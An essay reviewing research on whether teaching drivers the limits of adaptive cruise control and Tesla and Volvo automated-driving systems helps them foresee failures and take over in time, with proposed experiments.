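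For each group, the researchers would report hits and false alarms separately, along with perceived predictability. They would need enough people to detect a difference large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 8.6 percentage points in accuracy, so 100 per group would be a reasonable start.

If the control group foresaw 40% of the failures and the group that had the lesson foresaw 70%, with no more false alarms, that would be strong evidence for advance teaching. If hits and false alarms both rose and sensitivity stayed the same, the lesson would only have made drivers more wary. The sceptics would have their best evidence yet if drivers given explanations felt better able to predict the car but foresaw no more failures than the control group.

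The drivers would return a month later for a new set of clips. Drivers who had taken the lesson would get no reminder, because new owners cannot count on one either. Drivers with the live display would still have it, since it comes with the car, but they would spend the month before the test using it on ordinary drives in a simulator, and some might have stopped looking at it by the end.

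## Whether knowing a system's limits leads users to act in time

A driver who predicts failures well in a simulator still has to respond to them in time in traffic. Suppose her car steers and controls its speed under her supervision, and she has read that it may not brake for a stationary object when the vehicle ahead swerves round it. This helps only if she has learnt the limit and still remembers it months later. She must also notice that it applies now, even though the vehicle ahead is blocking her view. Then she has to decide not to wait for the car to react, and steer or brake before she reaches the object.

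The chance that she gets through all five steps is

P(acts in time) = P(learns) × P(remembers) × P(notices) × P(decides) × P(acts soon enough)

where each probability assumes that she has managed the steps before it. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, she acts in time on 47% of occasions. Perfect teaching would raise the first figure to 1 but the total only to 52%. These numbers are invented, and the chain is not her only protection, since a driver who has never heard of the limit may brake simply because she sees something in the road. But they show how a good lesson could prevent few crashes.

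### What drivers remember

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a speed the driver chooses and slows it when necessary to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors cannot handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to intervene. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied how drivers' first information about ACC affects them later. In a simulator, 51 people drove the same 56 km of motorway three times within six weeks. They all used the same ACC, but beforehand a third received a correct description of it, a third an idealised description that left out its problems, and a third a description that included problems that never occurred.

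While driving, participants worked on a visual task unrelated to the road. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, explains that drivers who expect trouble should do less of this task, so their completion rate indicated whether they were anticipating a problem. This is a useful measure of foresight because it relies on behaviour rather than self-reports.

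| Description of ACC | Caution, judged by the visual task | Trust over the three drives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Drivers eased off the task when a real limit might matter | Rose steadily |
| Idealised | Drivers eased off only after they had met the problem once | Fell steadily and did not recover |
| With problems that never occurred | Caution about these problems had declined by the second drive | Started lower, then rose |

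The first row is good evidence for teaching drivers about a system's limits in advance, since drivers who knew about a limit prepared for it before the system had failed them. The results also suggest that a manufacturer can tell customers about these limits without losing their trust. Linja's students trusted Tesla's system less after her tutorial, but in this study the drivers who permanently lost trust were those who had heard nothing about the problems.

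The third row is more worrying. Those drivers were right to stop expecting problems that did not exist, but a driver cannot easily tell a false warning from a true one about something rare. Suppose a car mishandles one in every 1,000 junctions of a certain type, and its owner crosses ten of them a week. On average she will wait about two years for the first failure, and until then her experience will be the same as if the warning were false.

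A later study on real roads found that drivers also forgot limits that did exist. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues followed drivers new to ACC. According to the dissertation, 15 drivers read the relevant parts of the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel. Limits they never encountered tended to disappear from their mental models. Beggiato measured these models with a questionnaire, which shows what drivers believed about the system but not how they would have responded to a forgotten limit. He recommends reminding drivers of the limits periodically, perhaps on the car's screen.

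### Manuals and training

Many drivers never learnt the system's limits. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* cites research showing that drivers rarely consult manuals to find out what a system can do, and adds that manuals may be too technical for many of them.

Warnings about a system's limits vary in how useful they are to drivers who read them. *Is a flick-through enough?*, an analysis of manuals for driver-assistance systems, quotes a warning on page 181 of the Ford Ranger manual against using cruise control on winding roads, in heavy traffic or on slippery surfaces. A driver can recognise most of those conditions. Tesla told the first users of FSD Beta, a test version of FSD, that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", and asked them to be especially ready to act around blind corners, at intersections and in narrow spaces. This warning is candid,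 but an ordinary trip across town may include all three many times, so it would not help a driver pick out the intersection where the car is likely to fail.

Training studies have had mixed results on whether knowing a system's limits makes drivers respond sooner. DeGuzman (2019), in *Driver Gaze Behaviour*, trained 16 drivers to identify predictable failures of an automated car. When one of these was coming, they changed how they monitored the car, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner than they did for unpredictable failures. But all 16 were trained, so it is unclear how much of this they would have done without training. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* describes a simulator experiment by Gaspar and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control (ACC) failed to detect an object ahead. Drivers with strong mental models of ACC responded faster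 than those with weak ones.

The largest training experiment of this group found no such benefit. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, gave 96 people training that described a car's steering assistance as either more or less capable. They also set the assistance to a high or low level, so the training was wrong for some drivers. Participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they sometimes had to text or watch a video. Midway through the track session, either the car left its lane or the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow one.

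On public roads, drivers whose training had led them to expect more of the car were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of what the car could actually do. Neither the training nor the car's actual ability affected how quickly drivers responded when a slow vehicle appeared unexpectedly. Several drivers, spread across all the groups, did not brake and left it to the adaptive cruise control.

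The emergency itself had more effect. Afterwards, drivers in every group were more likely to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and paid less attention to the video and the texts. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behaviour.

A simulator study, *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, found that drivers took longer to react to a malfunction than they would when driving without automation, even if they had read the manual and knew they could override the system. The study suggests requiring drivers to watch a short video before they can switch the system on for the first time, and perhaps again at intervals, though it did not test whether videos work better than manuals.

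### Drivers who watched the obstacle and hit it

The best-known evidence that knowing a system's limits may not lead users to act comes from Volvo. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) put 106 company employees who did not work on automated driving in a car that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly round a test track. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. The leading car then swerved round a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

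In the first of three experiments, 30 people received only brief instructions to supervise, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. Drivers had their eyes on the road for about 79% of the drive on average, but more than a third looked away or closed their eyes for over eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. This inattention is called automation complacency, and it tends to get worse as systems become more reliable, a problem known as the irony of automation.

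In the other two experiments, the researchers tried to prevent this. The car reminded drivers to look at the road when their attention wandered, and some drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. In the second experiment, 16 people read a two-page manual about the car's limits. In the third, 60 people had classroom training about a week before the drive, with videos of what they should do. This time the car neither braked nor warned of the obstacle.

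In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed these 76 drivers' responses in more detail. They report that the instructions had covered the relevant limit by giving objects in the lane as an example of when to intervene. The table shows how many drivers crashed.

| Instruction | Hands | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
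| Manual | Free | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom | Free | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom | Free | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Classroom | On the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Classroom | On the wheel | Car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and, where required, their hands on the wheel. But nine of the 30 who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training and could let go.

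The timing suggests that the failure came between noticing something was wrong and acting on it. Drivers could first see the obstacle about 11 seconds before reaching it, but the leading car then hid it until about three seconds before. Afterwards, drivers rated from 1 to 7 how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time, roughly seven and a half seconds before the obstacle. But the typical low-trust driver began to steer 1.9 seconds before the obstacle, and the typical high-trust driver only 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the difference is about 16 metres. Among those who crashed, a third never touched the wheel and about half never steered.

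All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, and 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act. One driver in the second experiment was about to steer but held back because she thought the car would avoid the bag. Victor and colleagues conclude that seeing a threat and having hands on the wheel are not enough if the driver doesn't understand that she has to act. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how expecting the car to act delays a driver's response. An obstacle appears to grow as a car approaches it, and a person driving normally brakes when it grows more than she expected. A driver who thinks the car is about to brake waits until the obstacle looks larger before she reacts.

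These results leave open whether the training helped. No untrained drivers faced an obstacle for which the car did not brake, so nobody knows whether they would have done better or worse than 28%. Nobody met the obstacle while driving manually either, and a few people might have hit it even then. Participants rated their trust after the event, so crashing could have affected their ratings. A rubbish bag on a closed test track is also not very frightening, and some participants said that hitting it would probably not have been dangerous. The experiments do show that many drivers waited for the car to act when it was not going to, even after clear instruction and with reminders to pay attention.

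It is also unclear whether these drivers had forgotten the limit or remembered it and failed to apply it. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, a driver who remembered the rule about objects in the lane might still have felt that this car would cope. In the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. It then steered back by itself after 8 to 18 seconds, which may have kept them confident by teaching them that it would correct its own mistakes.

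### What drivers report about real use

On public roads, drivers sometimes take over because they foresee a failure. Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot, most of whom also had FSD Beta. Some said they switched the system off before a manoeuvre they did not trust it to complete safely. Others did so in bad weather, on unfamiliar roads, or after the car did something wrong, such as running a red light. Users also took over for reasons unrelated to danger, including embarrassment in front of other drivers and enjoyment of driving.

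The interviews show that some owners anticipate failures when they use these cars, but not how well they do so. Once a driver has taken over, she cannot know whether the car would have failed. A driver who takes over at every left turn across traffic will report many avoided failures, even though the car might have handled most of those turns. Drivers also cannot report failures they did not foresee unless something made them notice. The interviews therefore provide neither the hit rate nor the false-alarm rate used in signal detection.

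The participants were also unusual, since the researchers recruited them through Tesla forums and social media, and 91% were men and 30% engineers. If even these enthusiasts misjudge the system, ordinary owners probably do too, but the enthusiasts' successes are weaker evidence of how other owners would do.

Two other analyses of these interviews reflect less well on the drivers. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* found that people used Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. Some didn't realise this or trusted the system too much, while others wanted to test its limits. Drivers who know where a system might fail can therefore choose to use it there out of curiosity. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, asked whether the car behaved as drivers expected and whether drivers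 understood and accepted their responsibility for it. They found that the car often fell short of drivers' expectations in bad weather or on poor roads, and that drivers followed safety instructions inconsistently. Because all three papers draw on the same 103 people, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate samples would be.

Drivers who receive no explanation of the car's behaviour make up their own. Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 people, 12 of whom drove Teslas, for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*. They asked about folk theories, the informal explanations people had built from experience. One driver thought his car stopped at the top of a hill because it could not detect the road beyond. Another avoided using the system near crowded boardwalks. A third thought the car dodged only things that looked like traffic cones.

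These theories work much like failure patterns, since drivers use them to decide when to trust the car. But the theories can conflict. One driver believed the system stopped working when there was too much around it, while another thought it stopped on empty roads because there was too little. Both may be right about different cars or situations, but Perry and Ammari found that drivers lacked the information to check. A live display might help, as CW-Net's low cyclist reading helped Motional's safety driver. The interviews cannot show which theories are accurate, or whether drivers formed them before or after the car misbehaved.

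*What were they thinking?* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin-Madison, describes a simulator study in which the university's researchers Zhang, Mehta and McDonald observed drivers instead of relying on their memories. Drivers who chose to take control from the automated car reported lower trust than others, looked more at the control for switching the automation off, and showed reduced activity in four regions of the brain. The link between low trust and taking over fits the Volvo results, but drivers can distrust a system without foreseeing its failures. The researchers could not predict drivers' decisions from their gaze and brain activity. They plan to test how information given before the drive affects trust, which would address the question of explanations more directly.

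### Repeating the explanation or relying less on the driver

This evidence may mean that drivers need explanations more often and closer to the moment of danger. Beggiato's drivers prepared for limits they knew about, and their knowledge faded only when nothing renewed it. The drivers in the Volvo experiments had their classroom lesson a week beforehand, then saw the car manage without them for 30 minutes. A reminder just before the obstacle might have changed their expectations. Pipkorn and colleagues predict that a warning would make drivers respond sooner.

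A car cannot warn its driver about an obstacle it does not detect. It could warn her only about circumstances it can recognise, such as a place where other cars have failed or a vehicle ahead that blocks the view. Most of those warnings would be unnecessary. If the car mishandles one in 1,000 junctions of a certain type and gives a reminder at each, then on average 999 of every 1,000 reminders will be unnecessary. Each of these adds to her experience that nothing goes wrong. Such experience led drivers in Beggiato's study to disregard limits they had never encountered.

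The rival interpretation is that people cannot reliably supervise a system that rarely fails, however well they understand it. On this view, it is little comfort that 55 drivers (72%) avoided the obstacle. Preventing 72% of crashes is much better than having no supervisor, but not if an unfinished system was put on the road because a driver would be supervising it. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions* adds that the law may presume drivers can take over at once when a system malfunctions, although they need time to react.

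If explanation is not enough, manufacturers could monitor drivers more closely. Tesla's cars already do some monitoring, and owners in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describe the car switching its assistance off after they forgot to nudge the wheel. The Volvo experiments show that checking only hands and eyes is not enough, because a driver can look straight at an obstacle and still expect the car to avoid it. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) therefore looked for earlier signs in the behaviour of 54 of the Volvo participants and identified three patterns: looking too little at the road ahead, staring too fixedly at it, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common and appeared in 70% of those who crashed. A car that detected these patterns could slow down or end the assistance before an emergency, though it would have to avoid constantly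 interrupting safe drivers.

Restricting where the system works would mean drivers didn't have to remember where it fails. If a manufacturer knows that its car fails at a particular junction, it can make the car hand over control well before that junction instead of teaching every owner to expect trouble there. This is a strong argument against relying on explanations when software can recognise the conditions that lead to failure. The argument is weaker for temporary roadworks or odd signals, which a person would identify more easily than the car. Restrictions also do nothing about failures that nobody has found yet, and they lead to more manual driving, which carries its own risk of crashes.

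Victor and colleagues recommend designing automation either so that it does not depend on the driver or so that she unmistakably understands that it is only assisting her. The second option is a kind of explanation, which the driver would get from the way the car behaves. If she had to keep steering a little, every bend would remind her that she was still driving. Pipkorn and colleagues observe that drivers would probably steer more often, and trust the system less, if it kept to its lane less precisely. Less precise lane-keeping would probably be hard to market.

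### Evidence that could decide between them

An experiment to settle the disagreement would have to measure what drivers know separately from whether they act in time. Drivers could use a reliable system in a simulator for several weeks before it failed once. Some would get a lesson at the start, some a reminder as they approached the failure, some both and some neither. Another group would drive the same route manually, to show how many people would crash without the automation. For a random half of the drivers in each automated group, researchers would freeze the simulator just before the failure and ask what the car was about to do. The other half would have to respond to the failure itself.

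If 90% of reminded drivers predicted the failure when the simulator froze, but only 60% of those whose simulators kept running took over in time, better explanations could add little, and the remedy would have to be monitoring, restrictions or engineering. If few drivers predicted the failure after a lesson alone, but most predicted and prevented it after a reminder, the problem would be memory or recognition, and repeated explanation would be worth the annoyance. The groups would have to be much larger than Volvo's. Researchers would need about 130 drivers in each of the two groups they compared, not counting those whose simulators froze, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in crashes from 28% to 14%.

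Manufacturers could run a similar comparison on the road. At junctions where a system is known to perform poorly, they could randomly assign some cars to show a specific reminder and others to hand control back early. They could then use the logs to check whether drivers braked before or after the car made a mistake, and whether they still responded to the reminder after a year.

The figures that companies now publish do not show whether knowing a system's limits leads users to act in time. Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, prepared for regulators, compares North American collision rates under different kinds of control and presents FSD (Supervised) as at least as safe as the others on various measures. These rates cannot show whether drivers anticipated the failures they prevented. If drivers switch the system off where they distrust it, its collision rate also reflects easier driving.
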